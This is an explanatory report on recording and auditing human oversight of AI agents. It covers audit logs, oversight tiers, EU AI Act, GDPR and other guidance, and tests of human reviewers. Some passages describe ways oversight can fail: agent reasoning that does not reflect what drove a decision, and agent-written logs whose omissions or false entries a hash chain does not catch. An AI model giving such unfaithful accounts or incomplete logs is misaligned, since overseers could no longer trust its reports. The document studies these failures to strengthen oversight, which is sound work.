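The cybersecurity design by Fatouros and colleagues has the most detailed log of oversight decisions. For each action, the log records which of the three tiers the coordinating agent chose, and why. It also records prompts, tool calls, human decisions and refused requests. When someone upgrades a component, the log records who did it and a hash of the new component's description, so a later reader can connect a decision to the software that produced it. Fatouros and colleagues have not yet carried out their evaluation plan.

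Kaptein and colleagues represent each rule as a function, π. It takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes and shared facts about the organisation's other agents. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the action would break the rule. The engine combines n rules into one score:

v = 1 − (1−π₁)(1−π₂)…(1−πₙ).

The functions are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same score. An auditor can therefore recalculate the decision from the logged inputs and the rule version. This would not work if a language model made the decision and could produce a different result the second time.

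However, a combined score can make the reason harder to find. If ten rules each return 0.05, the combined score v is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A company that holds every action above 0.3 would send this one to a clerk, although no single rule required it and no one assignment record explains it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that low scores can add up, but they expect most practical rules to be yes-or-no tests, which are easier to trace.

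Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes a product that was still in development at Kyvvu, a company with which all three authors are affiliated. The product uses its scores as indications of severity, because nobody has yet checked them against actual rates of violation.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They propose a minimum audit record with the policy version, the evidence the agent retrieved and its origin, the tool calls with their inputs and outputs, the proposed and executed changes, and the checks that permitted the action. Recording both changes is useful when a person edits the agent's work. If the agent proposes £6,530 and the clerk corrects it to £6,350, a log of the executed payment alone would not show the agent's error.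 Bilal and colleagues also want separate entries for acceptance, modification, rejection, override and emergency bypass.

They have not built or tested this record. Their survey also suggests that there is little experience to draw on. Of the 28 works on language models that they audited directly, only 13 were operational systems, and none demonstrated broad control without a person in the process.

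| Design | What it logs about oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fatouros and colleagues | Tier chosen for each action, and the reason for the choice | Proposed; evaluation planned but not run |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Rule version, inputs, score and decision at each step | Conceptual; related product in development |
| Bilal and colleagues | Policy version, checks, and proposed and executed changes | Proposed in a survey; not built or tested |

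These designs can show which rule or tier applied, but they don't require a link to an organisation's reasons for adopting it. Kaptein and colleagues' engine comes closest, since it can refuse to run an agent without a documented purpose, risk classification and owner. The company could extend this check by refusing any rule without an "implements" line.

The identity-check system described in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* logged the identifier, version and retrieval time of every policy document the agent used, so a reader could trace each decision to extend the checks back to an approved policy. The paper reports that the system worked in normal operation, though this is a practitioner's observation and not a controlled test.

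### When an action fits no class

Suppose a supplier asks to be paid by direct debit, and the invoice agent tries to authorise it. The office's records cover instant transfers and cancellable payments, but not an arrangement that lets a supplier collect money repeatedly. Under IMDA's advice to deny actions the records don't cover by default, the engine would block the request, log that no class matched, and pass the task to an employee.

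Sending the request to a clerk for approval would be less safe, because nobody has decided what she should look for or checked whether her screen shows it. Her approval would also have no assignment record behind it. If the company wants the agent to handle direct debits, the finance director can write a short provisional record that puts them under HITL until there is evidence about how the agent performs.

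When an action is blocked, employees must do the work themselves and some payments will be late, so the company should count blocked actions by type. Thirty blocked direct debits in a month would suggest that it needs a new class. It should not add a class for "other payments", because the engine would then match every new kind of payment to that class and never report a gap. If an action fits two classes, the engine can apply the stricter rule and log both.

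The same principle applies when the controls fail. Kaptein and colleagues recommend denying the agent's actions when the policy engine is unavailable and regulations require its guarantees. A payments office can usually wait an hour for the engine to restart. An agent that defends a network during an attack may not be able to wait, so its assignment record should list any actions it is still allowed to take when nobody can approve them.

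### When a model chooses the oversight mode

A fixed rule can check an amount against a limit, but it can't easily detect whether an email comes from an impostor. Fatouros and colleagues therefore use an AI model to assign the tier, based on the type of action, its severity, its reversibility and the system's confidence. If the model assigns the wrong tier, an action that needs approval may run without it, so the company has to measure the model's errors as well as the clerks'.

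Their planned test on labelled examples requires a macro-F1 score of at least 0.9. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three tiers. Each tier's F1 is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of actions the model correctly places in the tier, FP is the number it wrongly places there, and FN is the number that belong there but that it places elsewhere.

A model can pass on this score even if it places many risky actions under too little oversight. Suppose a test has 100 actions in each tier, and the model's only errors are 15 Tier 3 actions that it places in Tier 1, where the agent acts alone. The F1 scores are 0.93, 1.00 and 0.92, with an average of 0.95. The model passes, although 15% of the riskiest actions would run without approval. It would get the same score if it had instead placed 15 harmless Tier 1 actions in Tier 3, which would only waste reviewers' time. The company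 therefore needs a separate limit on the share of actions that the model places under too little oversight.

Routing errors also reduce the catch rate. If a model sends 85% of wrong payments to a clerk and she stops 60% of those she sees, together they stop 0.85 × 0.6 = 51% of wrong payments. An assignment record that gave only the clerk's 60% would overstate the protection.

It is safer to have a fixed rule set the minimum oversight and let the model only add to it. The model could send a suspicious cancellable payment to a clerk, but it could not release an instant transfer that the rule holds for an approval that the assignment record requires. The model may still fail to flag a suspicious payment.

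### Why the agent's explanation is not the company's reason

IMDA warns that chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a model produces as it works, may not faithfully explain what the agent did, and cites Anthropic's article *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. An agent's explanation of its actions, however fluent, may therefore be unreliable as the recorded reason for an oversight decision.

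For example, the invoice agent might write that it classed a payment as routine because the supplier was familiar and the amount matched the order. Both facts could be true even if the words "urgent, pay today" on the invoice had determined the classification. The clerk can check the supplier and the amount, but she can't tell from the explanation whether they influenced the agent. The logged reasons in the design by Fatouros and colleagues have the same limitation if the coordinating agent writes them itself. Stated confidence scores can also mislead because, as Bilal and colleagues note, they are not automatically calibrated. An agent that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often.

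Dayos, the automation company, logs a "reasoning chain" and a confidence score for every action in its lowest-risk tier. A reviewer can judge from the chain whether the explanation is plausible, but checking whether the agent acted correctly requires comparing the original request with what the agent changed.

Explanations can still help engineers look for faults. IMDA describes tests by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included irrelevant personal details. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to use everything it received. The testers could investigate these possible causes by changing the instructions and running the agent again.

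*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves model reasoning out of its log. It argues that reasoning text differs between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to store it. IMDA's sample controls, however, include logging an agent's plan and reasoning. A company that keeps the reasoning for debugging should label it as the agent's output and store it apart from the assignment record.

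Even a faithful explanation of why the agent proposed paying a particular supplier £6,350 would not cover why the company requires approval. The company requires it because banks rarely recover instant transfers and its clerks catch enough errors to justify the cost. Only someone with authority over the company's money can adopt that as the company's reason.

### Keeping the log intact and complete

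An auditor can't rely on a log that the company could have changed after a loss. Append-only storage lets software add entries but not edit or delete them. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, someone who finds a mistake adds a correction that refers to the original entry, so both remain visible. IMDA likewise advises companies to ensure that nobody can delete records of an agent's failures.

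A hash chain makes later changes to the log easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of logging adds little overhead, and that most of the delay comes from content scanning and model-based checks.

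An unaltered log may still be incomplete. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every integrity check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. Zhao also cites a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent detected none of them, because a hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody entered and preserves false entries unchanged. A log kept outside that software detected all 28.

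Zhao therefore recommends a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao has not tested the full method, but accountants have long compared a company's books with independent records. The invented company could use its bank statement. If the statement shows 401 instant transfers and the action log shows 400, at least one transfer is missing from the log. The company should also look for logged transfers that the bank never made.

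### Privacy and access

A complete log would contain suppliers' bank details, the names and addresses of self-employed people, and how long each clerk took to make each decision. Keeping more of this data would let an auditor reconstruct more of what happened, but it would also give a thief or a curious colleague more to read.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest dividing the log in two. The company would make one part, with information such as rule versions, decisions and times, widely available for audits. It would keep the contents of the agent's inputs and outputs under stricter controls and open them only to investigate an incident. Fatouros and colleagues similarly store references to sensitive evidence where possible, instead of copying it into the log. The company can then delete an invoice it no longer needs or may no longer keep without changing an append-only log.

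If the log keeps a deleted invoice's hash, an auditor can confirm that the supplier's copy matches what the agent read, but can't recover the contents if no copy exists. Hashes also do not always protect privacy. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. The log should use a random reference for the account instead.

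*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes different views of the log for different readers. In the paper's invented company, a clerk would see the payments she handles and their status. Engineers would see detailed steps and errors, preferably with account numbers masked. An auditor would see rule and software versions, the agent's permissions and any overrides. A supplier with a complaint would see only the action that affected it, the stated basis for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

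## What do laws and official guidance require organisations to write down?

No major law or framework requires an assignment record, but several require parts of one. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply or use certain AI systems to arrange and document human oversight. In data protection law, the rules for some decisions about people depend on whether a person took a real part in making the decision. Frameworks from the United States, Singapore and international standards bodies add voluntary advice. Most of these rules are stricter about describing the oversight measure than about giving the reasons for it or proving it works.

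### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent". An agent falls under the same rules as other software if it meets the Act's general definition of an AI system, which covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

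Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not mention human-in-the-loop (HITL) or human-on-the-loop (HOTL) oversight by name. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, by contrast, ties human involvement to a decision's impact level.

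Article 14 instead requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Either mode could meet these requirements. But if nobody can reverse an action in time, an overseer can override it only before it runs, which favours HITL.

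The Act comes closest to prescribing HITL for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write the technical documentation listed in Annex IV. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a written reason for an oversight mode, because a provider can't assess which measures are needed without connecting them to a risk. Point 2(b) requires the rationale for key design choices and any trade-offs the provider made to comply. If a provider decided against prior approval because it would slow the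 system down, that trade-off seems to belong there.

Annex IV is less clear about whether providers must show that human oversight works. Point 2(g) requires test reports and the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other requirements for high-risk systems. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so a strict reader could expect a measured result for it, such as the share of errors that overseers catch. But the Annex doesn't mention such a result, and a provider might report only that the stop button works.

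### How providers and deployers divide the paperwork

Suppose the invented company's German office buys an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and drafts rejections. The vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The table below shows how the Act divides duties between them.

| Article | Who is responsible | Duty | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, with Annex IV | Provider | Write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, under Article 18 |
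| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | See Articles 19 and 26 |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions for use that describe the oversight measures | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
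| 27 | Some deployers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights, including how they will carry out oversight | None specified |

Small companies can provide the technical documentation in simplified form. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 also requires the logs to identify the people who verified each match, as an approval record would.

The documentation requirements are weakest for deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, but may organise their own staff to do so. Article 26 does not require them to write down why they chose a particular oversight mode or how they know that their overseers can cope.

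The provider can't fill this gap alone, because it doesn't know how many recruiters each customer employs. Its instructions might tell a recruiter to confirm every rejection, but an office that receives 3,000 applications a month and names its only recruiter as the overseer couldn't realistically follow that instruction.

Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they will carry out oversight. It mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It usually doesn't apply to ordinary private employers.

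*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, takes a stricter view of the evidence a deployer needs. It warns that companies often point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. It recommends documenting the reviewer's name, her authority to decide, the events that require her to intervene, the person she escalates to, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These details would describe the oversight measure well, but a company could supply all of them without explaining why the reviewer acts before the agent rather than afterwards.

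Under Article 26, banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. They keep the agent's logs with the documents that law already requires. A bank's reasons for an oversight mode may therefore be in its ordinary governance files instead of a separate AI file.

### When the duties apply, and who is outside them

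The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.
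- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that most AI falls outside these duties. The invented invoice agent probably does, since Annex III does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. If so, the company has no duty under Articles 11 to 14 or 26 to document why a clerk has to approve a £6,350 transfer, although it may have other reasons to do so. The German office's recruitment agent is covered because Annex III lists recruitment.

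High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the German office starts using the recruitment agent in November 2027, the agent could remain exempt for years, unless an update counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

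A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. Suppose the German office buys a general office assistant whose vendor has clearly excluded its use for recruitment, and then sets it up to rank job applicants. This change of purpose makes the assistant a high-risk system and the company responsible for its technical documentation, including the assessment of oversight measures that the company could otherwise have expected from the vendor.

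### Human approval does not remove the high-risk label

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a recruiter's approval does not take a company's agent out of the high-risk category. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* explains that classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. Oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. An assignment record that puts every rejection under HITL can therefore help show that the company oversees the agent, but not that the agent is low-risk.

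Human review can still affect whether a system qualifies for an exemption in Article 6(3), which covers systems that pose little risk despite a listed use. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes two of the exemption's four grounds. One covers systems that only prepare for an assessment. The other covers systems that look for patterns or deviations in earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". For example, after a recruiter has scored all the applicants, a tool might flag two similar applicants with very different scores. The tool could qualify if she then reviews the scores properly instead of letting it change them.

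The exemption is narrow and doesn't cover systems that profile people. An agent that ranks applicants by predicted performance is likely to be profiling them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* adds that to rely on the exemption, a provider must document a self-assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. This is one of the few places where the Act requires a written argument for a classification rather than a description of controls.

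The draft also prevents a company from avoiding the rules by dividing the work among several agents. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that linked agents count as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent extracts qualifications from applications, a second scores them and a third sends the rejections, the company has to assess all three together, even if the third looks like a simple email tool. The company can still choose a different oversight mode for each action class, as long as it also considers what the agents do together.

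The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still called the guidelines a draft in early September 2026, after the consultation had closed on 23 July. SRD Rechtsanwälte, a law firm, says there is no formal timetable for adoption, but *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the software vendor Secure Privacy, says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy nevertheless expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should record its reasons.

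### Spain's guide to the two modes

The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives much more direct advice on choosing between the modes in its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). The guide came out of a Spanish pilot project for testing AI under regulatory supervision. It isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

In the guide, HITL means that a person intervenes in every action before it happens, and HOTL means that the action is fully automated but a person can reverse it later. This definition of HOTL is broad, so a weekly review of rejected applications might qualify if the company could still reopen them. AESIA also says the human-in-command level always applies, because people remain ultimately responsible for the system and its critical decisions.

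AESIA usually recommends HITL for high-risk systems, even when they handle many actions. It does not particularly recommend HOTL, because harm to people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. The point about reversibility is sound, but the advice on volume is doubtful. AESIA acknowledges that a high volume often makes HITL impossible, yet does not explain how a company should review thousands of actions carefully. This is a serious gap, given how many wrong actions people approved in the experiments.

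The guide applies its advice to two invented systems. The first, a smart insulin pump, proposes a patient's next dose. AESIA assigns it to HITL because a wrong dose could immediately endanger the patient's health. A doctor must use the patient's blood values to validate or adjust each dose before the patient fills the pump. The second system proposes how much financial aid a family should receive. AESIA again chooses HITL, mainly because of the decision's effect on the family, but also because the system only makes proposals and the decision isn't urgent. A public official checks the family's economic and social circumstances before validating the amount.

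The examples lack detail as models for an assignment record. A late insulin dose can also harm a patient, but AESIA doesn't discuss how quickly the doctor must respond or what happens if she is asleep. The aid example does include the time available as a reason, but not the number of applications per official or the share of wrong amounts that officials notice. Neither example compares HITL with a rejected alternative, and since both systems are placed under HITL, a company that wants to justify HOTL has no example to follow.

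AESIA lists 32 documents that can help providers and deployers with the technical documentation the Act requires. One of them, for the deployer, "explains the level of autonomy (HITL/HOTL)" of the system. This is probably the closest thing to an assignment record in the European guidance, but it is unclear whether "explains" means giving the reasons for the mode or only describing how it works. Another document sets out the governance procedure for that mode. The provider's manuals must cover the mechanisms that support the mode and the procedure for stopping the system. Like Bilal and colleagues, AESIA wants the log to contain both the action the system proposed or carried out and the one a person finally chose. For a self-assessment, the guide refers companies to a separate questionnaire that also covers the Act's other requirements.

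### Tests of the overseer in AESIA's guide

To test for automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs. For example, the pump might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor passes if she notices the error, marks it and gives the correct dose. For the aid system, the error is an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs.

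AESIA would restrict this mode to test environments, because an error planted in a live system could lead to a real one. That caution makes sense for insulin, but test results may overstate how often the doctor catches errors during normal work. A hospital that wanted to plant errors in live work, as the invented invoice company does, would need a reliable way to discard any wrong dose that a doctor approved.

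The list of documents includes the provider's description of the forced-error mode, but no separate report of how the deployer's staff performed in these tests. AESIA also sets no pass mark. A deployer could therefore run the tests, learn that its doctors miss half the errors and still have every document on the list.

### Standards for human oversight

Technical standards could eventually settle what counts as enough documentation. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a system complies with a requirement if it follows a harmonised European standard that covers the requirement and has been published in the EU's Official Journal. Such a standard for oversight would give companies a much clearer idea of what their Annex IV assessment should contain.

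That standard is late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The most relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Providers can't wait for it, because the Digital Omnibus set fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards appear. If there is no harmonised standard, Annex IV requires the provider to describe its own solution in detail.

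The standards may not help much with agents either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the draft standards don't use "agent" as a category. It advises providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A company could also use the inventory's list of external actions as a starting point for defining action classes.

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidelines that the Commission plans to issue on the requirements for high-risk systems and on their risk and quality management. Providers must also have a plan for monitoring a system after its release, and according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must issue guidance with a template for this plan by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to ask providers to collect evidence of how well overseers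 perform, which Annex IV does not clearly require.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have their own projects on the controllability of automated AI systems (ISO/IEC TS 8200) and guidance on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105). A company can use such documents to design its oversight, but an international standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless Europe adopts it as a harmonised standard.

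### Human involvement in data protection law

Human involvement can change which data protection rules apply to a system, though it doesn't change the system's classification under the AI Act. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

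If the German office's agent rejects applicants automatically while a recruiter watches a list of the results, the oversight is HOTL. Article 22 would probably still apply, because the agent makes each decision before the recruiter considers it. If she instead properly reviews every application before the rejection goes out, the decision is not solely automated. The choice of mode therefore affects whether Article 22 applies, which gives the company a strong incentive to claim HITL even if the recruiter does little more than click.

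In their guidelines on automated decision-making, last revised in 2018, European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They also advise companies to record the degree of human involvement, and at what stage it happens, in their data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must cover necessity, proportionality, the risks and the measures against them, so a company could reasonably include its reasons for choosing an oversight mode.

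A decision may count as automated even if a person approves the outcome. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A recruitment agent's ranking might raise the same problem. If the recruiter reads only the top twenty applications, the agent has in effect rejected everyone else, even though a person approves the final list.

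The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and put the test of meaningful human involvement into statute. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act allows significant decisions to be automated in more cases than the EU's rules do, provided that people receive information about the decisions and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, remain restricted.

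These rules rarely affect the invoice agent, because most of the suppliers it pays are companies. But if the agent refused to pay a self-employed designer who depended on the money, the effect on her might be significant enough for the rules to apply. The company might then have to give her a way to reach a person, even if it had put refusals under HOTL because they were easy to reverse.

Neither law requires a company to compare HITL with HOTL, but both require it to be able to demonstrate compliance, which puts some pressure on it to prove that the review is real. Evidence that the recruiter has enough time to read the applications and sometimes changes the agent's ranking for good reasons would be much stronger than a log of clicks.

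### Voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Item MAP 3.5 calls on organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, in line with their own policies. "Assess" could include testing whether the process works, but the item specifies no measure. NIST's companion Playbook suggests evaluating whether oversight practices are valid and reliable, then testing them again after major changes. An organisation that followed this advice would have a reason to measure its catch rate, but not necessarily to explain why it chose one mode of oversight over another.

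ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance. The organisation must produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and justifies including or excluding each one. The standard therefore requires written reasons, but at a much coarser level than a class of actions. An organisation could justify having event logs or a process for responsible use without explaining why instant transfers need approval and cancellable payments don't. It must also audit its management system and evaluate how well the system performs, but this doesn't have to include testing an individual clerk.

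Singapore's IMDA framework is also voluntary, but it comes closer to an assignment record than most of the binding rules do, because it covers approval checkpoints, remaining risk and audits of human oversight. However, it has no form for recording why each oversight mode was chosen.

| Rule or guidance | Oversight measure | Reasons for choosing it | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider | Required | Partly required, through the assessment of measures needed and the rationale for design choices | Test reports required, but no specific measure of overseers |
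| EU AI Act, deployer | Required | Not generally required | Monitoring and logs required, but no test of overseers |
| AESIA | Document on HITL or HOTL recommended | Unclear | Forced-error tests suggested, without a pass mark |
| GDPR and UK rules | Required for many significant automated decisions | May belong in the impact assessment | Company must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| NIST, MAP 3.5 | Recommended | Not specified | Assessment recommended; Playbook suggests testing |
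| ISO/IEC 42001 | Depends on the controls chosen | Required for each control, not each action class | Audits and evaluation of the management system |
| Singapore | Recommended | Acceptance of remaining risk recommended | Regular audits recommended |

### Using one record for several rules

The German office could use one assignment record for "rejecting a job applicant" under several of these rules. The entry on overseers would help show that the recruiter has the competence, authority and time that Article 26 requires. The entry on harms could go into the data protection impact assessment if it covers how a wrongful rejection would harm the applicant and not just the company. The entry on versions should include the provider's instructions for use, because a change to them may change what the recruiter has to do.

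The entry on the oversight mode has to be clear to readers who use the labels differently. An engineer, someone who follows AESIA's guide and a data protection authority would all understand "A recruiter reads each application before seeing the agent's ranking, and no rejection goes out until she approves it."

Organisations should decide how long to keep each record, because the Act sets different periods for different records. Suppose the provider puts the recruitment agent on the market on 1 March 2028, and the German office uses it to reject an applicant on 10 May. The provider must keep its technical documentation until March 2038, but the office might delete the log of the rejection as early as November 2028. If the applicant complained in December, the office could show how the provider had designed the oversight but not what its own recruiter did. Article 26 requires the office to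 keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The office should therefore check how long applicants have to bring a claim, then keep the logs, the approval records and the matching version of the assignment record at least that long. Data protection law limits how long it may keep personal data, so it should also record why it needs that period.

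## How do reviewers use the record, and how can they test it?

The people who choose an oversight mode often write the assignment record too, so someone who took no part in the choice should check the record. That reviewer may be deciding whether to turn on the agent, auditing it a year later, enforcing a law or investigating a loss.

### Four reviewers and their questions

A risk committee, or whoever else approves deployment, reads the record before the agent first acts and judges whether the reasons justify deploying it. In the invented company's British office, the committee could approve instant transfers under human-in-the-loop (HITL) oversight, refuse them, or lower the £20,000 limit. No document can show how the clerks will perform after six months of real work, so the committee might approve the agent for three months and ask for new test results.

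Internal auditors later check whether the company still does what it wrote down. They usually can't change the oversight mode, but they can report a failure to the board and confirm that managers fix it. The approval records show that a clerk approved a transfer, but not whether she compared the account numbers first.

A regulator checks whether the arrangement meets a legal duty. Depending on the law, it may order changes, impose a fine or stop the agent's use. For decisions about people, European data protection guidelines require more than token human involvement, but *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, cautions against simply adding a person to the process. Even a well-written record therefore can't show that the arrangement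 meets the duty without evidence of what the person did.

Suppose a clerk approves an £18,000 transfer to a forged account. An investigator would ask what the finance director knew when she chose HITL, and whether the clerk had a fair chance of noticing the forgery. The investigator could recommend a different mode, more staff or, if the facts support it, disciplinary action. The record contains a clerk's warning that three minutes is too short to phone a supplier, but the investigator can't tell from it whether a phone call would have exposed this fraud.

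### Green's case for evidence before adoption

Of these reviewers, only the approving body can prevent a bad choice before it does harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments should use that opportunity much more. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research suggests they can't.

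He describes people both trusting algorithms too much and overriding them too often. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. A policy that permits a flawed algorithm because a person checks it may therefore make things worse, since officials stop worrying about the algorithm and the check doesn't work.

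Green would require the agency to complete two stages before adopting an algorithm. It would first write a justification of both the algorithm and the proposed oversight. Uses that violate fundamental rights would be prohibited. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. It would then test people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that people can carry out the oversight and that decisions improve. It would also have to plan how to monitor the oversight afterwards.

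In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Green's default assumption is that oversight doesn't work until someone shows that it does. Under that assumption, if the assignment record has no measured catch rate, the company could not treat the question as open and start anyway. His argument also qualifies the idea that a high error rate favours HITL. He thinks officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. Similarly, a company whose clerks correct one payment in five should ask why it uses that agent at all.

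### Cost, feasibility and the replies

The most obvious objection to testing is the expense. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that the tests need people trained in empirical research, for instance in psychology or human-computer interaction. One study may not be enough for a reliable conclusion, results from one setting may not apply in another, and an organisation may have to test again after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry about small businesses, which often can't afford a compliance department.

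Green replies in part that he asks for this only in high-stakes decisions, and that experiments with laypeople are quick to run online. A company can also match the size of the test to the stakes of the decision. In the invented office, clerks spent five hours reviewing 100 planted errors, at three minutes each. Preparing the errors took longer, but the test was still cheap compared with the losses that remain under HITL, which are about £400,000 a year. The same test would be hard to justify for an agent that books meeting rooms.

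Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to daily work. Green treats them as preliminary and relies on later monitoring to correct them, so an agency would still approve the system before it had the best evidence. A month-long trial could provide some of that evidence before approval, with the clerks reviewing the agent's real proposals while staff continued to make the payments by hand.

Public approval is harder to adapt to a company. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge, and few people would want to vote on a limit for supplier payments. The nearest equivalent is probably a committee whose members gain nothing from an early launch. That may be enough for an agent that handles invoices, but if the agent rejects job applicants, the committee leaves out the applicants, who have the most to lose.

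Finally, refusing to use an agent leaves the work with people, who also make mistakes. Green answers that an agency can reform a process in other ways, so the choice isn't limited to the algorithm or the status quo. That's fair, but the approving body still needs to know the manual work's error rate before it can tell whether refusal is safer.

### How Canada sets the level of human involvement

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish a written assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025.

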